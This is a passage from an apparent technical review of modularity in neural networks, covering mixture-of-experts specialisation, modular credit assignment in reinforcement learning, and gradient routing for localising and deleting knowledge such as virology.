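The toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues suggest why experts might have cleaner representations than dense layers. The networks had to compress a list of 100 features, most of them zero at any time, and then reconstruct it. The dense network had 20 hidden dimensions, and the mixture-of-experts networks divided the same number among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

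The dense network stored the most features per dimension, so it relied most on superposition. As the number of experts rose, the features per dimension fell toward one. Features in different experts can't interfere with each other, as any two features in a dense network can. In a smaller example with 20 features and 6 dimensions, using experts reduced capacity. The dense network represented 10 features, while three experts with 2 dimensions each represented 8 in total.

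The mixture-of-experts model stored features more cleanly, but the dense network reconstructed its input better at every level of sparsity. The gap shrank as the number of experts grew. The paper is inconsistent about whether this comparison used the balancing loss. It defines "monosemantic" as having no interference between features rather than having one neuron per feature, so the toy result doesn't directly explain the clean neurons that Herbst and colleagues reported.

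Even in these small networks, many experts had no clear role. In 100 networks with ten experts each and ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly, and another 387 represented exactly one. When that feature was the only one in the input, the router sent the input to that expert 67 per cent of the time, but only 18 per cent of the time when other features were also present. An expert's absence from the log is therefore poor evidence that its feature was absent from the input.

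Lasy and colleagues also use interference to explain why experts mix subjects. If features interfere only with others in the same expert, it helps to group features that seldom occur together, such as herbs and preprocessor directives. An expert full of related medical features would have to represent many of them at once. They suggest that load balancing adds to the effect. When a batch of text covers only a few subjects, spreading its tokens evenly over all experts forces tokens on the same subject apart. This second explanation seems less likely for OLMoE, whose batches of 4 million tokens presumably cover many subjects, unless the balancing worked on smaller portions of each batch. No one has directly tested either explanation in a large model.

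### What an expert receives and what it responds to

Routing can be misleading even when an expert appears to have a clear subject. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, trained image networks with 4, 8 or 16 experts, two of which processed each image. Each version had about 46 million parameters in total and was trained from ten random starting points. The networks learned to recognise two altered copies of the same photograph, without category labels.

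The experts seemed to specialise in categories such as trucks, birds or planes, judging by the images the router sent them. The researchers then bypassed the router, ran every image through every expert, and looked for the images that produced the largest output. On images similar to the training data, one expert seemed to respond most strongly to deer. On a broader set of 26,107 photographs covering 1,854 kinds of object, it responded most strongly to grainy textures, which the deer photographs also had.

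They also used 66 properties derived from human judgements, such as "metallic" or "animal-related", to predict both the router's scores and the size of each expert's output. In a network with four experts, one expert's router scores were highest for animals, earthy or powdery things, and food, but its output was largest for fine-grained patterns, followed by repetitive or spiky shapes, then animals. The properties explained 42 to 54 per cent of the variation in router scores, but only 13 to 20 per cent of the variation in output size.

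Bypassing the router shows what an expert can respond to, including images it would never receive in normal use. This is better evidence of what the expert has learned than of how the network processes an ordinary image. But it does show that the name of the category an expert receives does not reliably describe what the expert computes. The networks were small, and each expert shrank as more were added, which is unusual for large models.

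The divisions people would choose may not suit the network either. Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, trained a network to reconstruct sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. With five experts, one for each category, the test error was 16.6. When the router learned its own division, the lowest error was about 15.7, with seven experts. The two extra experts may explain part of this gain, though learned routing also did better with most other numbers of experts. All experts ran during training, so every sketch could update every expert. Only the finished network used one expert at a time.

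### Grouping examples by their gradients

The balancing loss evens out how much each expert is used, but it doesn't measure whether the examples sent to the same expert change its weights in compatible ways. Li and colleagues therefore train the router to group examples whose gradients point in similar directions. Despite the similar name, their method differs from gradient routing, in which the developer sets the grouping instead of the router learning it.

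For each expert, their method adds up the gradients of the examples assigned to it, squares the length of the sum, and divides by the number of examples. The sum is longer when the gradients agree, because conflicting gradients cancel out. Suppose three gradients each have length 1, the first two have a dot product of 0.9, and the third has a dot product of 0.2 with each of them. If the first two share an expert, the squared length of their sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. Dividing by 2 gives 1.9, and the third gradient adds 1 by itself, for a total of 2.9. Either of the other pairings gives 2.2. An earlier method that looks for conflicts would not distinguish between these groupings, because all three gradients broadly agree.

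Training adds this score to the router's objective and treats the gradients as fixed, so the extra term changes only the router. The main comparison used five mixtures of five to eight text-classification tasks. The researchers added eight small adapters as experts to each of two frozen language models, with four active at a time. They calculated purity, the share of an expert's total gradient length that comes from its main task. The table gives averages over both models, all mixtures and five runs.

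| Training of the router | Accuracy | Variance of load | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task error only | 75.9% | 0.031 | 0.437 |
| With a penalty on uneven load | 75.6% | 0.010 | 0.443 |
| With a standard balancing loss | 75.7% | 0.008 | 0.442 |
| With gradient grouping | 77.0% | 0.015 | 0.565 |

Both balancing methods evened out the load but left purity almost unchanged. Gradient grouping raised purity and improved accuracy by 1.10 percentage points over training on the task error alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.66 to 1.53). In another setting, where the whole language model could change, the gain was 1.07 points. On one of the mixtures, gradient grouping took about 4 per cent more time per training step.

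The method compared groups of up to eight examples from the same task, so task information may have helped it separate them. Even so, a purity of 0.565 means about 44 per cent of an expert's gradient still came from other tasks. Different tasks can teach the same skill, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but it means an expert's use doesn't reveal which task it learned from. The study only fine-tuned models to classify English text, and it is unknown whether the method would help train a large model from scratch.

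### Many small experts

If experts serve unrelated purposes because there are too few of them, one remedy is to add many more. The autoencoders for gpt-oss-20b had 131,072 features in each layer. An even split would give 4,096 features to each of 32 experts, but only about 1.3 to each of 100,000.

Monet, introduced by Park and colleagues in 2025, follows this approach. Chaudhari and colleagues describe it as increasing the number of experts to the size of a vocabulary, so that developers can edit a model's abilities by changing which experts are active. Lasy and colleagues say that routing becomes increasingly monosemantic with so many experts. MoE-X, by Yang and colleagues, instead uses wide experts with ReLU units and a router that accounts for how sparsely each expert's neurons would respond.

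Readable designs have drawbacks. Lasy and colleagues object that MoE-X needs more experts than is efficient for a given amount of computation, and more than strong open models typically have. An ordinary router needs a row of weights for every expert. If a token's representation has 2,000 numbers, a router for 32 experts has 64,000 weights, and one for 100,000 experts would have 200 million in every layer. Designs with that many experts therefore need a more efficient way to score them. A separate expert for each feature also wouldn't make the shared attention layers easier to trace.

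Lasy and colleagues suggest that existing models may have enough distinct units if researchers look at combinations of experts, or at the path a token takes through successive layers. Choosing 4 experts out of 32 allows 35,960 combinations in a single layer. A combination might have a clearer meaning than any of its members, but researchers could not remove it separately, because each expert belongs to 4,495 combinations.

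## Does keeping updates separate help a system learn?

When a router sends a token to a few experts, training on that token updates those experts but not the others. It is easiest to study whether this separation helps a system learn in reinforcement learning, where a system takes actions and learns from rewards. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues argue in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (2021) that training can change one part without disturbing the others only if the signals that correct the parts are also independent.

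One example is a kitchen where one cook heats the tortillas, another adds the meat and a third wraps the burritos. Bad meat makes the customers ill, and they write angry reviews. The second cook should respond by changing the meat. If the first cook also responds by no longer heating the tortillas, the kitchen has to relearn something it already did well, and its quesadillas, which also need heated tortillas, get worse.

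### How one reward reaches several actions

A policy-gradient method gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. When an action earns a reward, training raises the logarithm of that action's probability. For the chosen action *a*, with *s*ₖ as the score of action *k*,

log *p*ₐ = *s*ₐ − log Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)

The slope is 1 − *p*ₐ for the score of the chosen action *a* and −*p*ₖ for the score of any other action *k*. Training multiplies these slopes by the reward and the learning rate.

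A value method estimates how much future reward each action will bring and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The simplest version keeps a table with a separate entry for every action in every state, and a reward changes only the entry for the chosen action.

Suppose there are three equally likely actions, the system picks the first, receives a reward of 1, and the task ends. The value table starts with zeros. Before multiplying by the learning rate, the changes are:

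| Method | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Value table | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The system has learned nothing about the second and third actions, but the policy gradient has still lowered their scores because one probability can rise only if others fall. The value table now also ranks the first action above the others, but the values it stores for them have not changed.

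### A definition of independent updates

Chang and colleagues treat the function that scores one action as one part of the system. They call a system dynamically modular if its parts change independently at each update. More exactly, if we know all the parts before an update and everything that happened in the run that led to it, seeing how one part changed tells us nothing more about how another changed.

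They measure information by the length of computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and the algorithmic mutual information of two strings is what we save by describing them together:

*I*(*x* : *y*) = *K*(*x*) + *K*(*y*) − *K*(*x*, *y*)

If two random strings of a million bits each are unrelated, the shortest program that produces both is about two million bits long, and their mutual information is about zero. If one is a copy of the other, the shortest program is only about a million bits long, so their mutual information is about a million bits. All such equations hold only up to a constant that depends on the programming language. A condition after a vertical bar, as in *K*(*x* | *z*), means that the program receives *z* as input, and *z* does not count toward the program's length.

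Let *f* stand for all the parts before the update, *x* for the record of the run, and *f*ₖ′ for part *k* after the update. Dynamic modularity requires, for every two different parts *k* and *j*,

*I*(*f*ₖ′ : *f*ⱼ′ | *x*, *f*) = 0

The modularity constraint applies the same idea to the corrections δ₁, …, δ_T that a learning algorithm computes for the *T* decisions in a run:

*K*(δ₁ | *x*, *f*) + … + *K*(δ_T | *x*, *f*) − *K*(δ₁, …, δ_T | *x*, *f*) = 0

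Describing the corrections together must take no less information than describing them separately. Chang and colleagues prove that a system stays dynamically modular if and only if its parts were independent at the start and its corrections satisfy this constraint. The proof assumes that the update rule applies each part's corrections to that part alone.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a test on a graph replaces the constraint. The graph has a point for every quantity in the update and an arrow from each quantity to whatever the algorithm computes from it. The test treats the record of the run and the parts as they were before the update as known. The algorithm fails if two corrections are still connected through a quantity that isn't known, typically an intermediate result used to compute both. In causal inference terms, the known quantities must "d-separate"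 the corrections. A researcher can apply this test by reading the algorithm, before training anything.

The step from the formula to the graph is weak, so the information theory supports the graph test less than it appears to. Anyone who has the record and the old parts can rerun the algorithm and get every correction. If the algorithm is a short, fixed program, the corrections need almost no further description, and their mutual information is about zero for every method, including policy gradients. Whether the theory avoids this problem depends on what it assumes about the algorithm's internal steps, and the paper is inconsistent about this. A lemma assumes that the steps are not of constant length, while the appendix assumes that they are. The graph test still shows which corrections depend on a common intermediate result.

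### Which methods pass the test

Every policy-gradient method fails. The sum in the softmax is an intermediate result that enters the corrections for all the actions.

Value methods differ in how far ahead they look. Some add up the rewards over several steps, and these fail too, because the same sum enters the corrections for several decisions. Single-step methods look only at the next state:

correction = reward + discount × (best value in the next state) − (current value)

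The discount is a number, usually slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The idea is close to the one behind Samuel's checkers program. Single-step methods pass the test as long as the sequence of decisions contains no cycles.

Suppose a system has learned to take actions A, B and C in order for a reward of 1 at the end. Rewards are not discounted, so it values each action at 1. The task then changes so that C earns nothing.

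| Method | Correction for A | Correction for B | Correction for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all later rewards | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Single step | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The single-step method corrects only the decision that went wrong, but it protects the other decisions for only one update. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of C falls to 0.9, and B receives a correction of −0.1 on the next attempt unless the system has found a better last action by then. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the parts do not stay independent over many updates.

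The condition about cycles matters because if two steps in a run lead to the same state, both corrections use the best value in that state. Chang and colleagues set such runs aside as special cases. But in their experiments, a system that tries the wrong door stays in the same room, so a run with repeated mistakes contains cycles. The theorem therefore applies better to a system that already performs a task well than to one still searching for the solution.

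Shared weights also break the guarantee, because the parts are then no longer independent at the start. Suppose a network estimates the value of one action as *w* and that of another as 2*w*, with *w* = 1. The first action turns out to be worth 2, and training with a learning rate of 0.1 raises *w* to 1.1. This also raises the estimate for the second action from 2 to 2.2, although the system never tried that action. The deep Q-network, a well-known value method, therefore lacks the guarantee, because it uses one network to estimate the values of all the actions. Giving each action its own network would restore the guarantee. A language model lacks it for both reasons, since it uses the same layers to score every possible next token and a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities.

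### Credit as a payment

Single-step credit has an older form, in which parts of a system pay one another. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, described it for systems of simple rules that react to messages and post new ones. Each rule has a strength, and the rules whose conditions are met bid for the right to act:

bid = *c* × specificity × strength

Here *c* is a small constant such as 1/8, and specificity measures how much information the rule's condition requires. A rule with a specificity of 2 and a strength of 80 bids 20. If it wins, its strength drops to 60, and the rules whose messages triggered it divide the 20 among themselves. On the next step, it receives the bids of any rules that its own message triggered. If these total 25, its strength rises to 85. Rewards from outside go to whichever rules are active at the time, and a rule survives only if it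 gains at least as much strength as it loses.

No rule has to store a long sequence of events, but credit moves back only one step each time the sequence repeats. Holland estimated that a rule acting *n* steps before the reward receives credit only after about *n* repetitions. His remedy was a general rule that stays active throughout a plan, such as going home. This rule is active at the start and when the reward arrives, so on the next repetition it can pass credit to the rule that started the plan.

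*A Local Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Feedforward and Recurrent Networks* (Schmidhuber, 1989) applies the idea to neural networks, with weight as the quantity exchanged. The units compete in winner-take-all groups. Each winner moves a small fraction of the weight from the connections through which it helped activate the next winners to the connections that had activated it. The total weight stays constant, except that rewards add weight and some drains away at the input units.

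In one test, the network had to detect whether exactly one of two inputs was on. It needed on average 155 presentations of each of the four input patterns to find a solution, but about 674 to find one that survived a further hundred presentations. Schmidhuber attributed this brittleness to the fact that units that lose a competition keep their weights. Suppose that on one pattern the winner's input is 1.01 and the loser's is 1.00. If an update on another pattern adds 0.02 to the loser's weights, the loser will win on the first pattern too, and the answer changes even though the old winner's weights haven't. Separate updates therefore don't guarantee separate behaviour when the parts compete, which may also help explain why winner-take-all blocks protected old tasks so unevenly.

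Neither version came with a proof that the payments lead to good decisions. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, supplied part of one by changing the auction. Each agent in their system controls one action and bids for the right to take it. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, an arrangement known as a Vickrey auction. It then collects the reward and, in effect, sells the new state to the next winner:

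utility = reward + discount × (highest bid in the next state) − (second-highest bid now)

If the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9, the highest next bid is 4 and the price is 3, the winner's utility is 1 + 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 1.6, and each loser's utility is 0.

The second-price rule makes it best to bid what winning is actually worth. Acting in this state is worth 4.6 to the winner, and any bid above 3 would have won at the same price. A bid below 3 would have given up a profit of 1.6. If a rival had bid 5, the winner would have had to pay 5 to outbid it, for something worth 4.6.

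The rule also leaves payments unbalanced, because an agent receives the highest bid from the next step while the bidder pays only the second-highest. A very high bid may then cost the bidder little while inflating the value of earlier actions, which the researchers compare to a market bubble. They solve this by giving each agent a clone that controls the same action. In the example, the clone would also learn to bid 4.6, so the price would rise to 4.6 and the utility would fall to zero. With clones, the utility is the same as the single-step correction, with bids in place of values.

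The 2020 paper proves that if every agent bids the true long-run value of its action, none can gain by bidding differently, and the system acts optimally. It doesn't prove that learning will reach this state. Without clones, there are also bad stable states. If two actions are worth 1 and 2 and their agents bid 100 and 0, the agent with the worse action wins and pays nothing, and the other agent would have to pay 100 to win.

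Chang and colleagues also tested how the auction adapts when the goal changes. The agents chose among three trained skills: opening a red door, going to a green goal and going to a blue goal. At first only reaching the green goal earned a reward, then only reaching the blue one. The auction adapted faster than a single network that chose among the same skills, and fewer of its weights changed, and those changed less. Chang and colleagues call the comparison of weights suggestive but not comprehensive.

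### Relearning one decision out of three

The 2021 study tested more directly whether separate corrections help a system adapt. It compared the auction with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient method, and with PPOF, a version of PPO that has a separate network for each action's score. PPOF's scores therefore share no weights, but the softmax still links their corrections.

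The tasks resembled a walk through a few rooms, each containing a key that fits one of several doors. The system received a reward only after opening the right doors in the right order. The researchers trained each method on 10 million samples, about twice as many as the methods needed, then changed one of the correct decisions and counted how many more samples each method needed to recover. They tested three changes to each of three arrangements of decisions, with ten random starting points. The auction recovered faster than both versions of PPO in all nine cases, although it had learned the original tasks about as fast as PPOF.

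The gap was widest when only the last decision in a chain of three changed, where PPO needed 13.9 times as many samples as the auction. The paper also uses this example to motivate its theory. In another experiment, a system learned one task, then a second with different correct actions, and then returned to the first.

| Method | Separate networks | Separate corrections | Samples to relearn the last decision, relative to the auction | Samples to return to the first task, relative to the auction |
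|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| PPOF | Yes | No | 6.1 | About 1 |
| PPO | No | No | 13.9 | More than 10 |

In the chain, separate networks account for a factor of about 2.3, the difference between PPO and PPOF. The remaining factor of 6.1 comes from whatever else distinguishes the auction. The training records fit the theory, since PPOF first lost the two decisions that were still correct and then learned them again.

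The auction's advantage over PPOF disappeared when the system returned to an old task. Separate networks were enough to prevent forgetting, and separate corrections added no measurable benefit. Chang and colleagues accept this reading and say there is still no theory of when each kind of separation matters.

Even the 6.1-fold gain may have causes other than independent updates. The auction differs from PPOF in other ways too, and the study included no value method with shared weights or with rewards added up over several steps. Such a method would have shown whether value methods adapt faster even when their updates are coupled. After so much training, PPO may also have chosen the old last action almost every time and so seldom tried the new one. The auction in the experiments also wasn't the pure single-step value method of the theorem, because each bidder used PPO's code to learn how to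 bid.

The counts refer to samples, and the auction took twice as long to process each one, so a 13.9-fold gain in samples would be about a sevenfold gain in time. The networks had two hidden layers of 20 units, and no correct sequence was longer than three decisions.

### Modular architectures with a shared error

Many modular systems train all their separate parts on one error. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested how much modularity helps by training about 20,000 models on artificial data. Every example came with a label for the rule that produced its answer. In the simplest case, each rule combined two inputs with its own pair of coefficients. The number of rules ranged from 2 to 32, and each modular system had as many modules as rules.

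They compared four designs:

- **Monolithic:** one large network receives the inputs and the rule label.
- **Modular:** each module computes an answer and a confidence, and the system adds up the answers weighted by confidence.
- **Modular with a restricted gate:** only the rule label determines the weights, so the other inputs cannot distract the gate.
- **Perfectly specialised:** the researchers assign one module to each rule in advance.

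The perfectly specialised design performed best in most comparisons, both on data like the training data and on data that differed from it, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. The ordinary modular design did only slightly better than the monolithic network. With few rules, the monolithic network often did as well or better.

The ordinary modular systems did not find the right division by themselves, although it was available and the rule label was among their inputs. Some modules covered several rules while others did almost nothing. One of the study's measures of this collapse is

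1 − (number of modules) × (share of the work done by the least-used module)

If eight modules divide the work evenly, each does 12.5 per cent and the collapse measure is 0. If the least-used module does only 2.5 per cent, the measure is 0.8. Collapse and specialisation both became worse as the number of rules grew. Restricting the gate to the rule label helped only slightly.

The results fit Chang and colleagues' argument better than the modest average gain suggests. When a system adds up its modules' answers and trains on the total error, as the early mixtures of experts did, each module's correction depends on the other modules' answers. In the perfectly specialised design, every module except the right one has a weight of zero, so each example updates only the module for its rule. Separate updates worked very well when someone had already divided the examples correctly, which gradient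 routing also requires a developer to do.

The experiments favored separation, however, because the rules were separate and there were as many modules as rules. Mittal and colleagues also drew new examples at every training step, so no model ran short of data. With limited data, a module that sees only one rule's examples might learn more slowly than a network that can use every rule's examples. The researchers left that case for later work. They also did not tune the settings of individual models.

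### What separation costs

Parts that learn separately cannot benefit from one another's examples. If a robot has ten actions and a separate network for each, all ten networks must learn to recognise a door. A language model built this way that chooses among 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 networks. Ordinary networks sometimes learn the same thing more than once even when nothing pushes them to. Those trained by Csordás and colleagues learned addition twice.

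Strictly local credit can also be slow. Single-step value methods have the same difficulty as Holland's rules, because a reward moves back roughly one decision at a time when the system updates its values after each run. Adding up rewards over many steps credits all the earlier decisions for a success at once, which is why it fails the graph test. The delay hardly matters in a chain of three decisions, so the 2021 experiments provide little evidence of how the auction would compare on a task with hundreds of steps.

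In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) compared shared and separate learning on tasks of varying similarity. They trained small recurrent networks on one task, then on a second, and then on the first again. In each task, the network learned where six plants belong on a circular dial in summer and in winter, with the same fixed angle between every plant's two positions. The second task used new plants, and its angle was the same as in the first task, slightly different or very different. One design had 50 units that served both tasks, and the other had two modules of 25 units, one per task, with a common output layer.

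The researchers also varied the size of the initial weights. Large initial weights tend to spread activity over many independent directions, while small ones tend to confine it to a few. With large initial weights, the two designs performed about equally well and had similar internal activity. They differed only when the initial weights were small. The modular network then represented similar tasks in overlapping directions, very different tasks in nearly perpendicular ones, and moderately different tasks in between. The single network did not show this pattern. Changing the initial weights also alters training in other ways, so Korte and colleagues do not attribute the result to the number of directions alone.

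This agrees with the account of superposition in the first section. Two tasks in the same network interfere mainly when the network has too little capacity for both, and only then can separate modules help by preventing interference.

Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*, an earlier account of the same study, point out that complete separation can remove transfer between tasks along with interference. Their design is close to that extreme. According to its equations, a module that receives no input stays at zero, so training on the second task does not change the first task's weights, apart from any constant terms. But the second module begins with untrained weights, even when the two tasks use the same angle and a shared network could have reused what it learned. Korte and colleagues conclude that a system should share what it learns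 between similar tasks and separate it between dissimilar ones. In this study they knew in advance how similar the tasks were, because they took the task sequences, including the angles, from an earlier experiment.

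## Can training be told where to store what it learns?

The best design that Mittal and colleagues compared assigned each module to a rule before training began. Developers can do something similar with text by labelling it in advance and deciding which parts of the network may learn from text with each label. They then know where a body of knowledge should be and can remove it by deleting that part, without searching the finished network for it. The methods differ in whether the assigned part works alone or together with the rest of the network, which matters most when some labels are missing.

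### One expert for each source of text

*DEMix Layers* (2021) replaces the MLP layers of a transformer with one expert for each source of text, such as scientific papers or court opinions. During training, each text's source label determines which expert is used, so the model doesn't need to learn a router. With eight sources, this consistently improved predictions on text from those sources. A developer can also add an expert for a new source, or remove one so that the model "forgets" a source.

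New text may resemble several of the eight sources or none, so using a single expert can make predictions worse. The finished model therefore estimates which sources a text resembles and blends the experts accordingly. Deleting an expert, such as the one for court opinions, doesn't remove everything the model learned from that source, because the experts share attention layers that are trained on all the sources.

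The separation in *FlexOlmo* (2025) is stricter. Each owner of a private data set trains an expert on that data without handing it over, and the developers later combine these experts with one trained on public text. Because the experts are never trained jointly, a user who lacks permission for one data set can exclude it by leaving out its expert. In tests with seven specialised data sets, chosen as realistic stand-ins for private data, adding the separately trained experts to the public one improved performance by an average of 41 per cent in relative terms. The combined model outperformed earlier ways of merging models by 10.1 per cent on average, and also did better than an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of computation.

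### Masking the chain rule

In DEMix, only one expert in each layer processes a given text, and that same expert learns from it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) separates processing from learning. The whole network processes every example, but a mask limits which parts learn from it.

Backpropagation computes how the loss *L* changes with a quantity *v* by adding up the effects through every later quantity *u* that depends on *v*:

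∂*L*/∂*v* = Σ (∂*L*/∂*u*)(∂*u*/∂*v*)

Gradient routing multiplies each term by a weight α, which the developer sets for each connection and each kind of example:

routed ∂*L*/∂*v* = Σ α × (routed ∂*L*/∂*u*) × (∂*u*/∂*v*)

If every α is 1, the rule is ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 blocks the correction on that connection, and a negative α reverses it. The rule works backwards from the output, so blocking a connection also stops corrections to any earlier weights that affect the output only through it.

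In practice, one line of code after a layer is enough. It replaces the layer's activity *a* with

*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × stop(*a*)

where *m* is the mask and stop(*a*) has the same value as *a*, but the software treats it as a constant when it computes gradients. The two terms always add up to *a*, so the network's output stays the same. Only the first term passes on a correction, which reaches the layer multiplied by *m*.

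A layer with two hidden units shows the effect. An input *x* = 1 passes through weights *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 1, so the units' activities are 2 and 1. The outgoing weights are *v*₁ = 1 and *v*₂ = 3, so the output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. If the desired output is 4, the error signal is 1. Ordinary backpropagation gives *w*₁ a gradient of 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 and *w*₂ a gradient of 1 × 3 × 1 = 3.

Suppose we want only the first unit to learn from this example, so we set its mask to 1 and the second unit's to 0. The output is still 5, because both units still run. The gradient of *w*₁ is still 1, but that of *w*₂ is now 0. The mask doesn't affect the outgoing weight *v*₂, which still receives its usual gradient of 1, the error signal times the second unit's activity.

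### Splitting an encoding of digits

Cloud and colleagues first tried to control where a small network stores different digits. The network, an autoencoder, compresses an image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They routed digits 0 to 4 to the top 16 numbers and digits 5 to 9 to the bottom 16. They also added penalties, mainly one that keeps the 32 numbers small.

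To check the split, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the bottom half alone, without letting it change the encoding. The table gives its average error per pixel.

| How the encoding was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routing only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| On 5–9 only, without penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
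| On 5–9 only, with a penalty on size | 0.27 | 0.11 |

With routing and penalties, the bottom half held almost no information about the digits 0 to 4, and the decoder produced nearly the same image for all of them. Routing without penalties did not separate the two groups of digits. The bottom half could then be used to reconstruct neither group, or both if each group had its own main decoder during training.

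The network in the fourth row never saw a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 in training, yet its encoding was good enough to reconstruct them, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. Controlling which data can update a part therefore doesn't control what that part can do, which is a risk for every method in this section. Cloud and colleagues call such abilities entangled, and regard separate encodings for different digits as unnatural for a network. When they extended the experiment to a classifier with 100 kinds of image, routing again split the encoding, but the classifier became significantly less accurate.

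### One dimension for California

The axes of a language model's residual stream normally have no meaning, as the first section explained. Cloud and colleagues gave one axis a meaning while training a 303-million-parameter model on educational web pages. Whenever the next word was "California", they blocked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 for every number in the residual stream except the first.

After training, the researchers looked for the words whose output weights pointed most closely along that one axis. "California" came first, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida, although they had routed only "California". Adding a constant to the model's activation along that axis while it generated text also steered what it wrote. Four of the five steered samples in the paper mention California, compared with none of the five unsteered ones.

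Routing one word thus moved related words too, along with some that have little to do with California. The 300 closest words include Kenya, Beijing and Saskatchewan, so the axis may represent places in general more than one state. Although the developer chose the location and the first example, how much else went there depended on training.

### Deleting a topic

If training has confined a topic to known neurons, deleting them should remove it. Cloud and colleagues tested this with a model of 28 million parameters and a collection of simple children's stories. The forget set, the data whose effect they wanted to remove, was the fifth of the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands. The remaining stories were the retain set. Their procedure has three steps:

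1. **Expand:** add 64 neurons to the MLP in each of the first five layers.
2. **Route:** train the model on all the stories, but limit what the original neurons in those layers learn from words typical of the forget set. The limit was strongest for "tree", weaker for "bird" and almost absent for "mom".
3. **Ablate:** delete the added neurons and repair the damage with a few training steps on 64 other stories.

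They compared the result with three alternatives. Data filtering trains a new model without the forget stories. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) takes a model trained on everything and scrambles its internal representations of the forget stories. The third trains a DEMix model with two experts and deletes the one for the forget stories.

When the researchers labelled every forget story, filtering was the most resistant to retraining on 64 forget stories, while retraining undid most of RMU's effect. When they labelled only some of the forget stories and treated the rest as ordinary ones, gradient routing removed more than any other method, including filtering, both before and after retraining.

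It also did the most damage to other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed. When prompted with a girl named Lily, the repaired model produced text that included "They looked man looked away from a big, searching for a toy." The result also depends on many settings, such as which words to route, how many neurons to reserve and how strongly to mask. For "tree", the researchers used a negative mask weight of −0.75, which pushed the original neurons away from predicting the word. The loss was also high on words in the forget stories that the researchers had not routed. This suggests a broader effect than making a few words improbable, which alone could have made the topic look removed.

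A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, and deleted those neurons after training. They then retrained the model for 32 steps on ordinary web text and for 20 steps on two texts about virology. The table shows how much higher the loss was than before the deletion.

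| Text | After deletion | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Virology, not counting the 20 routed words | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| Ordinary web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Deleting the 80 neurons at first hurt performance on ordinary text even more than on virology, so they were not a module for virology alone. After retraining, performance on ordinary text recovered almost completely and performance on virology did not, which is evidence for localisation. The second row shows that the effect extended beyond the routed words. But the retraining used 4,096 passages of ordinary text and only two texts on virology, repeated many times, so part of the remaining gap may be due to the weaker retraining on virology.

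### Absorption

Gradient routing's success with missing labels needs an explanation, because the unlabelled forest stories updated the whole network. Cloud and colleagues propose an effect they call absorption, in three steps:

1. Routing the labelled examples creates features in the reserved part that are useful for a broader task.
2. These features also help to predict related examples without labels, so the error on those examples is smaller.
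3. The rest of the network has less error to correct and does not learn the same features again.

Suppose the score for "tree" needs to rise by 1 point in a sentence about a forest, and the reserved neurons have learned from labelled stories to add 0.9. They also add 0.9 on an unlabelled forest story, so only 0.1 is missing and training makes only a small correction to the rest of the network. In DEMix, the forest expert would not run on that story, because the story has no forest label. The full 1 point would be missing, and the general expert would learn to add it.

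The story experiment fits this account. Deleting the DEMix forest expert made the model better at forest stories unless all the forest stories in the training data were labelled. The general expert had learned from the unlabelled forest stories and a much larger set of ordinary stories, while the forest expert was trained only on the labelled forest stories.

### Masking parameters instead of activations

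*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) attributes some of the damage done by the original method to where it applies the mask. The paper's method, Selective Gradient Masking, computes all gradients as usual and then sets the gradients of the protected weights to zero. We can see the difference in the two-unit example by adding an earlier weight *u* = 1 that produces the input *x* and is allowed to learn from the training example.

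| Weight | Should it learn? | No mask | Mask on activations | Mask on parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u*, before both units | Yes | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| *w*₁, into the first unit | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *v*₁, out of the first unit | Yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *w*₂, into the second unit | No | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| *v*₂, out of the second unit | No | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mask on activations causes two errors. It lets *v*₂ learn from an example meant only for the first unit. It also changes the gradient of *u* from 5 to 2, because it blocks the part of the correction that passes through the second unit. *u* then learns as if the second unit did not affect the output. The mask on parameters avoids both errors.

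The method also handles training examples in three ways. Examples with a forget label run through the whole network but update only the reserved part. A sample of the examples that clearly belong to the retain set runs with the reserved part switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. All other examples train the whole network normally, which allows absorption.

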